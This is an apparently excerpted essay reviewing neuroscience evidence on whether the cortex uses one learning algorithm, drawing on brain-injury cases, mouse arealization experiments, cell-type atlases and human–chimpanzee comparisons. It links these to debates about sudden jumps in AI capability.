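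The right hemisphere normally handles emotion in a speaker's voice, so sentences had to share its territory. Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody*, studied how, in 13 people with such strokes and 11 siblings. They selected equal numbers of the most active points for each task and measured the overlap between the two sets, A and B, with the Dice coefficient:

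2·|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

This measure is 0 if the sets share no points and 1 if they are identical. For comparison, the researchers flipped each sibling's left-sided sentence map onto the right hemisphere and measured how much it overlapped with the map for emotion. The overlap was smaller in stroke participants, so sentence processing had not simply moved into the area used for emotion. Yet neither function occupied less space than usual.

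Martin and colleagues suggest that the two functions separated through competitive specialisation. If one patch of cortex is slightly better at one aspect of speech, it comes to handle that aspect more often, while the other patch shifts towards something else. A single learning rule could produce this division from very small initial differences.

These participants were a fortunate group, since Martin and colleagues included nobody with chronic epilepsy or another neurological disorder. Most people who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities of some kind, as Makin and Krakauer note. The tasks were also too easy to reveal small deficits. The shift to the right hemisphere also seems to matter. *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children* reports that, among four-year-olds who had had such strokes, those whose language connections leaned further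 to the right had better language skills. *Structural networking of the developing brain* says that children without this shift may have lasting trouble repeating speech.

### A missing temporal lobe

*Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas* (Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman known as EG, who learned from a brain scan at 25 that she had no left temporal lobe. She probably lost it to a stroke before or around birth. She has a graduate degree, learned Russian well enough to dream in it, and scored in the 98th percentile on a verbal test. Her right hemisphere responds to sentences much as the left hemisphere does in most people.

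EG's left frontal lobe is intact, so the team could test whether the usual frontal language areas had developed there without input from a left temporal lobe. They found no sign of these areas in two sets of scans taken three years apart. Her left frontal lobe responded no more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonsense words, but it responded normally to difficult sums.

The single-algorithm reading can easily explain this result, since cortex that receives no language signals cannot learn to process language. But the explanation works only if the connections from EG's right hemisphere were too weak, or came too late, to supply those signals. The specialised-areas reading can also explain the result if the inherited programme for a frontal language area needs a trigger from the temporal lobe. The result may also be partly chance. Tuckute and colleagues found that a few ordinary volunteers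 also lack a frontal response to language in their less dominant hemisphere, which in EG is the left.

The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, seems to depend less on its usual source of signals. Each side connects mainly with the opposite side of the cortex. In *The cerebellum specializes for language*, Wang, Tuckute and colleagues (2026) found a language-selective region in EG's right cerebellum, although her left cortex has no language areas. The right cerebellum also responded to language in a 14-year-old girl who was born without a left hemisphere and has no language impairment. Wang and colleagues infer that the cerebellum has some organisation of its own, though language signals might also reach it by another route.

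### One hemisphere for words and faces

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere in childhood to stop severe epilepsy. In most adults the left hemisphere recognises written words, and the right is more active than the left in recognising faces. But an interview in Pitt Med's *Overheard* reports that patients with a single hemisphere score about 80 per cent at recognising both words and faces, whichever hemisphere remains. If the hemispheres came preprogrammed, according to the interview, one might expect children without a left hemisphere never to learn to read words, and children without a right one never to learn to recognise faces. *Cross-sectional and longitudinal changes in category-selectivity in visual cortex* (Liu, Granovetter and colleagues, 2024) gives an average score of 85 per cent for 39 patients, against 92 per cent for controls. People can get some answers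 right by guessing, so the gap in ability may be larger than the seven-point difference suggests.

Liu and colleagues also scanned three people who had lost visual cortex in the left hemisphere in childhood. All three had a word area in the right hemisphere. One of them, TC, was already 13 at the first scan, before the operation. According to hospital records, TC's language was in the left hemisphere. A region that responded to words appeared in TC's right frontal lobe at 13 years and 11 months, and another in the right temporal lobe at 15 years and 9 months. Activity in these new regions was less specific to words than normal, while in the other two patients the specificity was normal. Such a change may therefore still be possible in the early teens, though less fully than earlier in childhood.

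Recovery can be slow and incomplete even at younger ages. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) summarises a Paris study of six children whose language-dominant hemisphere was surgically disconnected when they were between four and eight. Their verbal comprehension returned to normal over three to eight years, but they remained weak at judging grammar and repeating words.

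### A boy who never learned faces

Adam, a boy who caught meningitis when he was one day old, did not recover in this way. Farah, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested him at 16 (*Early commitment of neural substrates for face recognition*, 2000). Scans had shown damage on both sides of his brain, in the region of V1 and in the areas further forward where adults recognise faces. He had watched the TV series *Baywatch* for an hour a day for a year and a half, so the researchers showed him photographs of its cast mixed with photographs of other celebrities and strangers. He could not name anyone. In the school cafeteria he usually waited for people to speak, because he recognised them by their voices.

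He was much better with objects, correctly naming 26 of 30 from colour photographs. Farah and colleagues argue that if visual cortex were interchangeable at birth, the parts that learned to recognise objects should have learned faces as well. They conclude that the genome must specify some distinction between faces and other objects, and where the brain handles each. By contrast, they cite evidence from cats, monkeys and people that early damage to V1 does relatively little harm.

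Adam's difficulty with faces has other possible explanations. His eyesight was poor, with gaps in his field of view, and he also had trouble with line drawings, naming 75 per cent of the non-living things and only 40 per cent of the living ones. The object tests were easier in one way, because he only had to say what kind of thing he saw, such as a teapot, whereas recognising a face means telling one individual from many similar ones. He may have lost a general ability to make fine visual distinctions. Farah and colleagues compared him with an adult patient who has a highly selective problem with faces and scored a little better than he did on the same drawings, so his difficulty with drawings does not set him apart from adults with the condition. But without testing whether Adam could tell similar objects apart, the case for an inherited face system is incomplete.

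### Why the mirror-image area?

Almost all the successful recoveries involved the matching area in the other hemisphere. Newport told Georgetown University Medical Center that early plasticity for language is "restricted to one brain region" and that the brain cannot move an injured function to just any area. Adam's damage was on both sides, so he had no intact matching area that could take over.

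One reason for the pattern is that the mirror-image area already processes some language. In ordinary adults the right hemisphere also responds to sentences, but less strongly, and some healthy people process language mainly on the right. Young children use both sides more equally. *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing Persists in the Right Hemisphere of the Mature Brain* reports that traces of this early activity remain in the matching areas of the adult right hemisphere. A stroke at birth may therefore let the right hemisphere keep a role in language that it would otherwise have gradually lost.

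The mirror-image area also has connections similar to its partner's and develops from much the same genetic instructions, so one-sided damage is a poor way to separate the three readings. On the single-algorithm reading, the right hemisphere took over language because it received the appropriate signals. On the shared-template reading, it also had suitable cell types and settings. On the specialised-areas reading, it contained a spare copy of the language circuit.

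Reading is more informative, because a spare circuit for it cannot have evolved. The word areas that Liu and colleagues found in the right hemisphere must have come from learning, guided by connections to language areas and by whatever makes that patch of visual cortex good at fine detail. This counts against a strict version of the specialised-areas interpretation, and it shows that a skill can move to the mirror-image area without an inherited programme for it.

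Adam's case is harder to explain on the single-algorithm reading. He had 16 years of experience with faces and enough working visual cortex to recognise most everyday objects, yet no other area learned to recognise faces. The best reply is that his surviving cortex lacked the detailed visual signals that face recognition requires. On the shared-template reading, the two damaged regions may have been the only ones with settings suited to faces. A child with small lesions in both face areas, but normal eyesight and intact early visual cortex, would be a better test.

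## Genes and cell types that differ between areas

Farah and colleagues inferred from Adam's case that the genome must mark out some parts of the cortex for particular jobs. Biologists have tested this idea more directly in mice, by changing an embryo's genes or its incoming fibres and seeing where each area forms. They have also measured how much the finished areas differ by recording which genes are active in millions of individual cells.

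### Protomap and protocortex

*Generating the Cerebral Cortical Area Map* (Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori, 2003) describes two accounts from the late 1980s of how the cortex divides into areas. In Pasko Rakic's protomap, the areas already exist in outline in the layer of dividing cells that produces the cortex's neurons, and new neurons carry their area's identity with them as they travel straight outwards. In Dennis O'Leary's protocortex, the young cortex is essentially uniform, and fibres growing in from the thalamus later make one patch visual and another auditory.

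The protocortex account seems close to what Mountcastle had in mind, but neither it nor the protomap account settles whether the cortex runs one learning algorithm. Genes could give each patch chemical markers that guide the right fibres to it, without giving it a different learning rule. Patches could also begin alike and end up with different learning rules, if fibres from the thalamus switched on different inherited programmes in them.

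Rakic's protomap account requires excitatory pyramidal cells to move straight outwards, and work in rodents found that they do. An earlier finding had seemed to rule out the protomap. When researchers used viruses to label dividing cells, some of the descendants spread sideways across the cortex, which would scramble any map they carried. The rodent work showed that most or all of these cells were inhibitory interneurons, which form outside the cortex and migrate into it.

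### Moving the map

Fukuchi-Shimogori and Grove (2001), in *Neocortex patterning by the secreted signaling molecule FGF8*, showed that they could redraw the map with a single protein. Cells at the front end of the embryonic cortex release FGF8, so a cell's exposure to it could indicate how far forward the cell is. The researchers used electric pulses to insert genes into mouse embryos at 11.5 days, soon after the cortex begins to make neurons, and examined the animals after birth. They tried three changes:

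- Extra FGF8 at the front enlarged the front areas, and the areas behind them shrank and shifted backwards.
- A decoy receptor that soaks up FGF8 shifted the borders forwards.
- A new source of FGF8 at the back produced extra whisker barrels, the clusters of layer 4 cells that each serve one whisker. In several mice these formed a separate second map, a mirror image of the first.

We would expect the mirror image if cells respond to the level of FGF8. With a source at each end, the level falls towards the middle and then rises again, so the same values occur twice, the second time in reverse order.

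The extra barrels seem to have been working touch cortex. They contained fibres from the part of the thalamus that serves touch. In preliminary experiments, destroying whisker follicles removed barrels from both maps, so the extra barrels still needed input from the whiskers. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori did not know whether the second map changed how the mice used their whiskers.

Other experiments also support the protomap. In some mutant mice with disrupted connections from the thalamus, the patterns of gene activity that foreshadow the areas still appear in the right places. Changing the activity of the gene Emx2 makes V1 larger or smaller, and the higher visual areas change size in proportion, as Zembrzycki, Stocker and colleagues (2015) report in *Genetic mechanisms control the linear scaling*. Deleting another gene, Nr2f1, from the cortex alone leaves all the sensory areas in place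 but makes them much smaller, according to *Structural and Functional Aspects of the Neurodevelopmental Gene NR2F1*.

These experiments show that the cortex has positional information of its own. They are weaker evidence against a single learning algorithm than they seem, because they changed almost nothing except the location or size of areas, which need not affect how those areas learn.

### Removing the input

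O'Leary's laboratory later found that both accounts were partly right. *Geniculocortical input drives genetic distinctions between primary and higher-order visual areas* (Chou, Babot and colleagues, 2013) describes mutant mice that lost the fibres running from the visual thalamus to the cortex. A visual region still formed, but V1 and the higher visual areas around it did not develop their usual differences in gene activity. Chou and colleagues concluded that genes in the dividing cells first set aside a broad visual region, and that thalamic fibres then split it into V1 and its neighbours. In the Salk Institute's *Salk scientists discover previously unknown requirement for brain development* (2013), O'Leary said that "genes only create a rough lay-out of cortical areas".

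Input from the thalamus can shape an area of the cortex before the animal has any sensory experience to learn from. *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits* (Guillamón-Vivancos, Aníbal-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that waves of spontaneous activity sweep through the thalamus of mouse embryos before the senses work. When experimenters made the waves more frequent, the corresponding primary areas of the cortex grew larger.

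Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity*, separated the effect of the eyes from that of the fibres connecting thalamus to cortex. They removed both eyes from four mice a day after birth, left these fibres in place, and compared the brains with those of four littermates four weeks later. Both groups had the same types of cell, but the mixture of types differed, mostly in V1, which became more like its neighbours in the eyeless mice. When given one small patch of V1 from an eyeless mouse and one from a sighted mouse, a program correctly identified which was which about 90 per cent of the time. Even so, V1 was as easy to distinguish from other areas in the eyeless mice as in the sighted ones.

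*Tissueformer* (2026) describes a program that draws the borders of cortical areas based on their cells. In the same brains, it measured V1 at an average of 7.1 square millimetres in the eyeless mice and 9.0 in their littermates. Chen and colleagues had found that the mixture of cells changed across the whole of V1, so the area probably measured smaller because the program did not classify some patches of it as V1, not because the physical border had moved.

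In mice, genes lay out the broad regions of the cortex, fibres from the thalamus divide them, and signals from the eyes adjust the result. The cortex therefore starts with some differences between regions, but genes in the cortex don't complete the map on their own.

### Cell types in mice

Tasic, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas*, measured how different two finished areas are. They chose V1 and a frontal area that helps to plan movements, near opposite ends of the mouse cortex. For 23,822 cells, they read the RNA that each cell had copied from its active genes, and then sorted the cells into 133 types with similar activity. Sixteen of the types were not neurons. The rest showed a sharp contrast:

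| | Excitatory neurons | Inhibitory neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Types identified | 56 | 61 |
| Types found in both areas | 5 | 59 |
| Genes that differ between matched cells from the two areas (median) | 78 | 2 |
| Average difference in the activity of those genes | 8-fold | 5.2-fold |

This contrast between excitatory and inhibitory neurons fits their origins and connections. Excitatory neurons form locally, in the layer that carries the protomap, while inhibitory neurons migrate in from elsewhere. Most excitatory neurons send fibres to distant targets, which differ between the two areas, whereas nearly all inhibitory neurons connect locally.

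The areas differ less than the 51 excitatory types they do not share might suggest. The method detected about 9,500 active genes in a typical cell, so 78 genes is less than 1 per cent of them. Both areas also had the same broad families of excitatory cell, such as those that project to other parts of the cortex and those that project to the thalamus. *Cell-type specific transcriptomic signatures of neocortical circuit organization* (2022), a reanalysis of the same data, found that a neuron's gene activity depends mainly on its family and less on its area. Tasic and colleagues acknowledge that the number of types also depends on how strictly the cells are sorted.

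Sampling only the two ends of the cortex also exaggerates the contrast. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* (2021) cites work that sampled the areas in between and found a gradual transition from one set of cell types to the other. Chen and colleagues mapped 10.3 million cells in nine mouse hemispheres and found that none of their fine-grained types belonged to a single area. A type typically occurred in 6 to 12 of the 37 areas examined. They measured only 104 genes per cell, so they could have missed small differences. But areas did differ in their mixture of types, which identified the area a small patch came from 69 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for shuffled data.

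Areas with similar mixtures of cell types tended to be strongly connected. Visual and auditory areas fell into one group, touch and movement areas into a second, and association areas, which combine information from several sources, into a third. If ferrets are similar, the rewired ferrets' auditory cortex was unusually well suited to visual signals. But visual signals routed to touch cortex also produced edge-detecting cells, so a swap can work even between areas in different groups.

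### Cell types in people

In *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (2023), Jorstad, Close and colleagues similarly surveyed eight areas in the brains of five people, using more than 1.1 million cell nuclei. They sorted the nuclei into 24 broad subclasses and found all 24 in every area. Motor cortex has no layer 4 visible under a microscope, but it contains the type of excitatory cell found in layer 4 elsewhere.

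The proportions varied much more. Layer 4 cells made up 3 per cent of excitatory neurons in one frontal area and 30 per cent in V1. The layer 5 cells that carry output from the cortex to other parts of the brain ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Many of these differences followed a gradient from front to back, as neuron density does.

V1 was the main exception. It had several excitatory and inhibitory types found nowhere else, and its ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons was more than double that of the other areas. V1 is the area neuroscientists know best, but it may be among the least typical, at least in people. This complicates the search for a standard circuit, because the canonical microcircuit came from recordings in visual cortex.

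V1 also stands out before birth. Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, mapped more than 18 million cells from human fetuses at 15 to 34 weeks of gestation. Most areas blended into one another from front to back, but by week 20 there was a sharp border between V1 and the neighbouring visual area, V2. That is too early for vision to have produced the border, though fibres from the thalamus might have helped.

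The layers of the fetal cortex are more uniform than its areas. Qian and colleagues found that each excitatory subtype settled at much the same depth in every area where it occurred, even when its numbers varied. *A consensus atlas of human brain development defines cell type-specific maturation trajectories* (2026) reports that the layers fill from the inside out, with layer 6 cells in place at week 15, layer 4 cells at weeks 20 to 22, and cells of layers 2 and 3 clearly visible only at week 34.

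*Cortical Cartography* (2021) reviews studies in which gene activity differed widely between areas of the developing human cortex and became more similar later, except in V1 and the medial prefrontal cortex. Many of these genes may therefore help build the areas and have little to do with how adult areas learn.

### Different rules or different settings?

None of these atlases measured learning. A list of active genes can show that two cells have different numbers of some receptor, but not how their connections change when both cells fire. To find out whether two areas follow different learning rules, experimenters would have to produce the same pattern of activity in both, measure how the connections changed, and repeat this for many cell types.

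Even that might not settle the question, because the line between a rule and a setting is partly a matter of description. Suppose that connections change according to

Δw = η·x·y·(a + b·R),

where R is a signal that reports reward. If a = 1 and b = 0, this is Hebb's rule. If a = 0 and b = 1, a connection changes only when there is a reward signal. Genes could set a and b by controlling how many receptors a cell has for the chemical that carries R. A neuroscientist could fairly describe this as one rule with two settings or as two different rules.

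Differences between areas matter to an engineer because they affect how much there is to copy. Much of what Tasic and colleagues found fits the single-algorithm reading, since the excitatory cells of the two areas differ in few genes and send their fibres to different places. Jorstad and colleagues found that the proportions of cells vary between areas and that V1 has cell types found in no other area. These findings, especially the second, fit that reading less well. The atlases come closest to what the shared-template reading predicted. The specialised-areas reading could still be right if areas wire the same kinds of cell into different circuits, but the finding that every area has the same 24 subclasses doesn't support it.

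### What fits in a genome

The number of specialised circuits that genes could describe is limited by the size of the human genome, whose 3 billion base pairs hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this with the brain's wiring. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one target from 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. A full list would therefore need

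10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Nielsen's estimate for the wiring was larger still. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. By the same method its full wiring diagram takes about 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes, and its genome can specify the diagram almost exactly.

Genes cannot list every connection in a human brain, as Nielsen also concluded, but that doesn't mean learning supplies the rest. Zador points out that a short rule can wire any number of neurons. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. It would also be hard for learning to specify every connection. To supply 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in the first ten years of life, a child would have to absorb about 12 million useful bits every second. Presumably most individual connections don't need to be exactly right, and many different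 wirings would work about equally well.

The genome has plenty of room for specialised circuits if it describes them by cell type. Jorstad and colleagues distinguished between 120 and 142 cell types in each area. With 130 types, there are 130 × 130 = 16,900 possible pairings of a sending type with a receiving type. If each pairing needs two eight-bit numbers, one for how often such cells connect and one for how strongly, one circuit takes about 270,000 bits. Anatomists have identified up to 180 areas in the human cortex, and a separate circuit for each would take about 49 million bits, or 6 megabytes, which is less than 1 per cent of the genome.

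The genome would need to hold more information than estimated, because genes have to build the circuits as well as describe them, and they also have to build the rest of the body. But the circuits would still fit even if the estimate were ten times too low. The size of the genome therefore doesn't rule out any of the three readings of the cortex.

### How much comes built in?

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thinks most animal behaviour owes more to the genome than to clever learning. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents. Natural selection should favour abilities that are present at birth. If one species has 98 per cent of its adult ability at birth, and a rival starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, the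 first will lose fewer of its young and breed sooner.

Evolution can pass these abilities on only in a form that fits into the genome, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. He suspects the limit is useful. A network with very many adjustable connections can match all its past examples and still fail on new ones. A small genome cannot store a separate solution for every situation, so evolution has to produce wiring rules that work in many. Mammals could in principle have evolved larger genomes, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times the size of ours.

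Zador offers this as an alternative to the view of Hinton and Yann LeCun, another neural-network pioneer, who both give learning the main role. Both sides agree that children cannot learn mainly from labelled examples. One AI training set contained more than 10 million question-and-answer pairs, and a child asking one question a second would need nearly four months without sleep to match it. Hinton and LeCun conclude that human learning is mostly unsupervised, meaning that it draws on unlabelled experience, which is plentiful. Zador grants that no known principle rules out an algorithm powerful enough for this, but he doubts that any learning algorithm could explain how some animals are competent within hours of birth.

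Some of the evidence since then counts against his view. His 2019 claim that AI did not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning is no longer true, and language models reached this point largely by learning to predict unlabelled text.

Zador's best examples are also weak evidence about the cortex. Spiders do not have one, and older parts of the brain may control a colt's first steps. The human cortex matters most for the argument about AI, but Zador himself treats humans as an outlier because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. His example of faces is more relevant. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, which supports Farah and colleagues' view that the brain treats faces specially from the start. But a simple built-in preference might be enough to direct the animal's attention to faces, and ordinary learning could then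 produce the rest of the brain's specialization for them.

Zador's view of the cortex is closer to Mountcastle's than his title suggests. He notes that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring, and he thinks a standard circuit with minor variations may support many different tasks. He also cites a theorem that no learning algorithm can do well on every possible kind of data, so even a single cortical algorithm would need built-in assumptions about the world.

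For AI, the dispute is mostly about where those assumptions come from. Zador argues that training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and a lifetime's learning. If he is right, an engineer who discovered the cortex's learning rule would still have to supply what evolution had added to it, through design or a great deal of extra training. If Hinton and LeCun are right, the rule would be most of what the engineer needed.

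## Human and chimpanzee brains

Zador disagrees with Hinton and LeCun about how much evolution had to add to a learning rule. A narrower question is how much it had to add to an ape's brain to produce a human one. If the human cortex is an ape's cortex with more of the same tissue, a modest increase in scale seems to have brought a vast increase in power. Some forecasters infer that AI could make a similar leap.

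Comparing human and chimpanzee brains does not test whether the cortex is uniform, because evolution could have enlarged a collection of specialised areas as easily as a uniform sheet. But extra cortex is more useful if it can learn any task, so people who believe the cortex runs a single algorithm have more reason to think that its larger size in humans explains the difference in ability.

### Neurons in apes and people

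In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons in a brain matters more for intelligence than the brain's size relative to the body. Biologists long attributed human intelligence to relative size, since our brains are about seven times as large as one would expect for a mammal of our weight. But capuchin monkeys have much larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, and gorillas do better in cognitive tests.

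She and her colleagues had used the isotropic fractionator to count the neurons in whole brains. Within each group of mammals, brain mass M grows with the number of neurons N roughly as

M ∝ N^a.

The exponent a is 1.55 for rodents and 1.06 for primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore 35 times as heavy, while a primate brain is only 11 times as heavy. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a 35-kilogram brain.

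For a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms, the rule predicts 93 billion neurons, and the human brain has about 86 billion. The fit is worse in the cortex, which has 16 billion neurons instead of the predicted 25 billion. Herculano-Houzel calls this slightly below expectations, though the shortfall is more than a third. The human cortex clearly doesn't have more neurons than expected for a primate brain of its size.

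Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives totals for the great apes, and *The elephant brain in numbers* gives figures for the cortex. The elephant's total comes from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 28 billion (estimate) | 8 billion (estimate) |
| Gorilla | 0.5 kg | 33 billion (estimate) | 9 billion (estimate) |
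| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.2 kg | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |

Humans have three times as many neurons as chimpanzees in the whole brain, which the biologist Robert Sapolsky, quoted by Dean and colleagues, called the biggest difference between the two species' brains. But most human neurons are in the cerebellum, and in the cortex the ratio is only about two. That ratio is uncertain. The chimpanzee numbers are predictions from the primate rule, so they are not evidence that chimpanzees follow it, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies whose averages for the human cortex range from 10 to 21 billion neurons.

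Gorilla brains are also about three times the size of baboon brains, yet gorillas have not transformed the world. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may rise exponentially with the number of neurons, or jump when that number passes certain thresholds, so similar increases in brain size could produce very different gains in intelligence. This is a conjecture, and the facts would also fit a change in something other than size between apes and humans.

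### More of the same tissue?

Dean and colleagues argue that enlarging an ape's cortex, perhaps by different amounts in different areas, could explain much or all of the cognitive gap between humans and other apes. They call this the scalable cortex hypothesis. They think the main benefit of a larger cortex would be deeper circuits, which could support longer chains of inference and sentences nested inside other sentences.

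A small change in development might be enough to enlarge the cortex. The cells that produce neurons first multiply by dividing in two, so k extra rounds of division multiply their number by 2^k. If everything afterwards stayed the same, one extra round would double the number of cortical neurons, roughly the difference between chimpanzees and humans. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that slight changes in gene regulation could have extended this growth. It reports that pregnancy lasts 38 weeks in humans and 35 in chimpanzees. In laboratory-grown tissue, one phase of these cells' division took 17.5 hours in human cells and 12.8 in chimpanzee cells.

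Human and chimpanzee brains also differ in ways other than size. Dean and colleagues cite more than a hundred genes that are more active in human than in chimpanzee cortex, an imbalance that does not appear in the heart or liver. Spindle cells, large neurons that may speed up communication between distant areas, are bigger and more numerous in people. Human neurons have about as many connections on average as chimpanzee neurons, but there are somewhat more connections within regions, and those between regions are somewhat faster. But people do not seem to have any cortical areas that apes lack.

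Researchers disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex is disproportionately large in humans. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats Brodmann's figures, in which it makes up nearly 30 per cent of the human cortex and 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) found that its share of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, is at most 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. For the white matter beneath it, which contains the long-distance fibres, the ratio was up to 1.7. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) found no clear difference in its share of cortical neurons, which was about 8 per cent in humans and other primates. These studies measured different things and may have used different borders for the region, but they suggest that human evolution changed the wiring of the prefrontal cortex more than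 its share of cells.

Dean and colleagues guess that extra cell division cannot explain every difference between humans and chimpanzees in the prefrontal cortex and the areas for language and vision. If so, humans have an ape's circuit plan with more tissue and some altered settings, as expected under the shared-template reading. Nobody knows how much of the human gain in ability came from the extra tissue and how much from the altered settings.

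People with only one hemisphere provide some evidence that the settings matter. The girl whom Wang and colleagues scanned has only her right hemisphere, yet her language is unimpaired. If that hemisphere has the usual number of neurons, her cortex has about 8 billion, as many as the estimate for a chimpanzee. It may have gained extra neurons to compensate, and she has been able to learn from other people all her life. Even so, a human cortex with roughly a chimpanzee's number of neurons can apparently learn language far better than any chimpanzee has.

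### The leap as an argument about AI

AI Impacts distinguishes two arguments for a jump in AI based on human evolution. The argument from hominid variation is that humans are far more successful than their relatives despite the short evolutionary distance between them. The returns to intelligence must therefore have risen abruptly, and AI research may also progress abruptly. The argument from brain scaling adds the premise that the main difference was brain size, so larger AI systems should be disproportionately better than smaller ones.

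These arguments have long interested people who worry about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, published an interview with Herculano-Houzel, *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014). Yudkowsky relies more on genetics than on neuron counts. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he argues that natural selection works by adding a few genes at a time. Human ancestors evolved to chip handaxes and outwit one another, yet their descendants can build nuclear plants, so a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee's brain must have opened up many domains at once. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of their environmental impact.

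If he is right, this is the best available evidence for step (d), the claim that partial versions of the algorithm achieve little. A chimpanzee would be a nearly complete intelligence that is almost useless for science or industry.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, replies that chimpanzees are no use for technology or science because evolution selected them for surviving and reproducing, which depends little on either. Natural selection also doesn't favor skills whose benefits come only many generations later, and an individual gains little by passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. A trait that is not under selection can change suddenly when circumstances change. But AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so Christiano expects AI's usefulness to improve smoothly.

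AI Impacts makes a similar reply and infers that if evolution had selected for human-like success, it should have been able to produce animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. The girl with one hemisphere is only weak evidence for this, because her brain developed from human genes.

Christiano also puts a limit on how strongly the human leap supports the idea that intelligence is unusually prone to jumps. Let p be the probability that evolution would have produced such a leap even if intelligence improved as smoothly as most technologies. Seeing the leap can multiply the odds that the idea is true by at most 1/p. Someone who first gives the idea a 10 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 9) could raise that to at most 18 per cent (2 to 9) if p is 0.5, or 53 per cent (10 to 9) if p is 0.1.

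Yudkowsky doubts that p is high, since theories that explain away the few awkward facts often deserve low prior probabilities. He grants that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for general ability, but objects that Christiano never shows what the new curve would be and goes back to assuming it is smooth. This objection is fair. Christiano's reply weakens the human leap as evidence for a jump but provides no evidence against one, so a forecaster who accepts it has to rely on how often other technologies jump.

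### Accumulated culture

Much of the gap between chimpanzees and modern people may come from accumulated culture rather than from differences between individual brains. Stout and Hecht (2017) point out that people grow up surrounded by skills and beliefs that no individual could recreate in a lifetime. Many animals also pass on traditions, but researchers dispute whether any other species builds on them from one generation to the next.

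The anthropologist Joseph Henrich centres his explanation on culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In his account, useful know-how gave an advantage to people who were better at learning from others. Natural selection then favoured larger brains and better social learning, which allowed more know-how to accumulate. He describes European explorers who starved where local people lived well. The explorers had ordinary human brains but lacked the local knowledge.

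Tests of young children support part of this. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but about twice as well on social tasks, such as copying a demonstrated solution. A child's brain at that age is already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, so size alone had not yet given the children an advantage in physical reasoning. But toddlers' brains are immature, and being tested by humans may have put the chimpanzees at a disadvantage on the social tasks.

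Fossils also indicate that humans made their largest gains in power with little or no increase in brain size. Based on skull volumes, Herculano-Houzel and a colleague estimated 27 to 35 billion neurons for *Australopithecus* and its relatives, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*. The last range overlaps with that of people today, so Neanderthals probably had about as many neurons as we do. People began farming only about 12,000 years ago, long after brains had reached their present size.

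Yudkowsky can accept most of this. He says that the later advances needed no new "brainware", and that the human brain is remarkable because it was already general enough to use them. Culture does not explain why human brains can absorb so much of it, but it does make the biological step smaller, because evolution had to produce only a good learner and centuries of shared work produced the rest. An AI system trained on human writing starts with much of that work already done, so it would not get the same boost from discovering culture.

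### Would a small change have been enough?

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* tests Christiano's reply by asking why chimpanzees lack advanced culture. Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks they have good general and social skills but seriously lack cultural ones, such as language, imitation and teaching. He gives rough probabilities that each of these is the most important reason:

- Advanced culture is not very useful to a species whose other skills fall short of ours (40 per cent).
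- Evolution does not select for it directly in such a species (45 per cent).
- It is too complex for such a species to evolve (15 per cent).

Christiano's reply fits best if evolution was not selecting for culture. Language needs a speaker and a listener, and the listener risks being deceived, so one individual with a new talent for language may gain nothing. Ngo notes that altruism faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, perhaps by starting among relatives. But he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

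If culture only becomes useful once other skills are good enough, the leap would be harder to avoid. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability c. The expected length of the chain, counting the first failed copy, is

1/(1 − c).

At c = 0.9 the chain lasts 10 steps, at 0.95 it lasts 20, and at 0.99 it lasts 100. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more valuable, even if there had been selection for culture all along.

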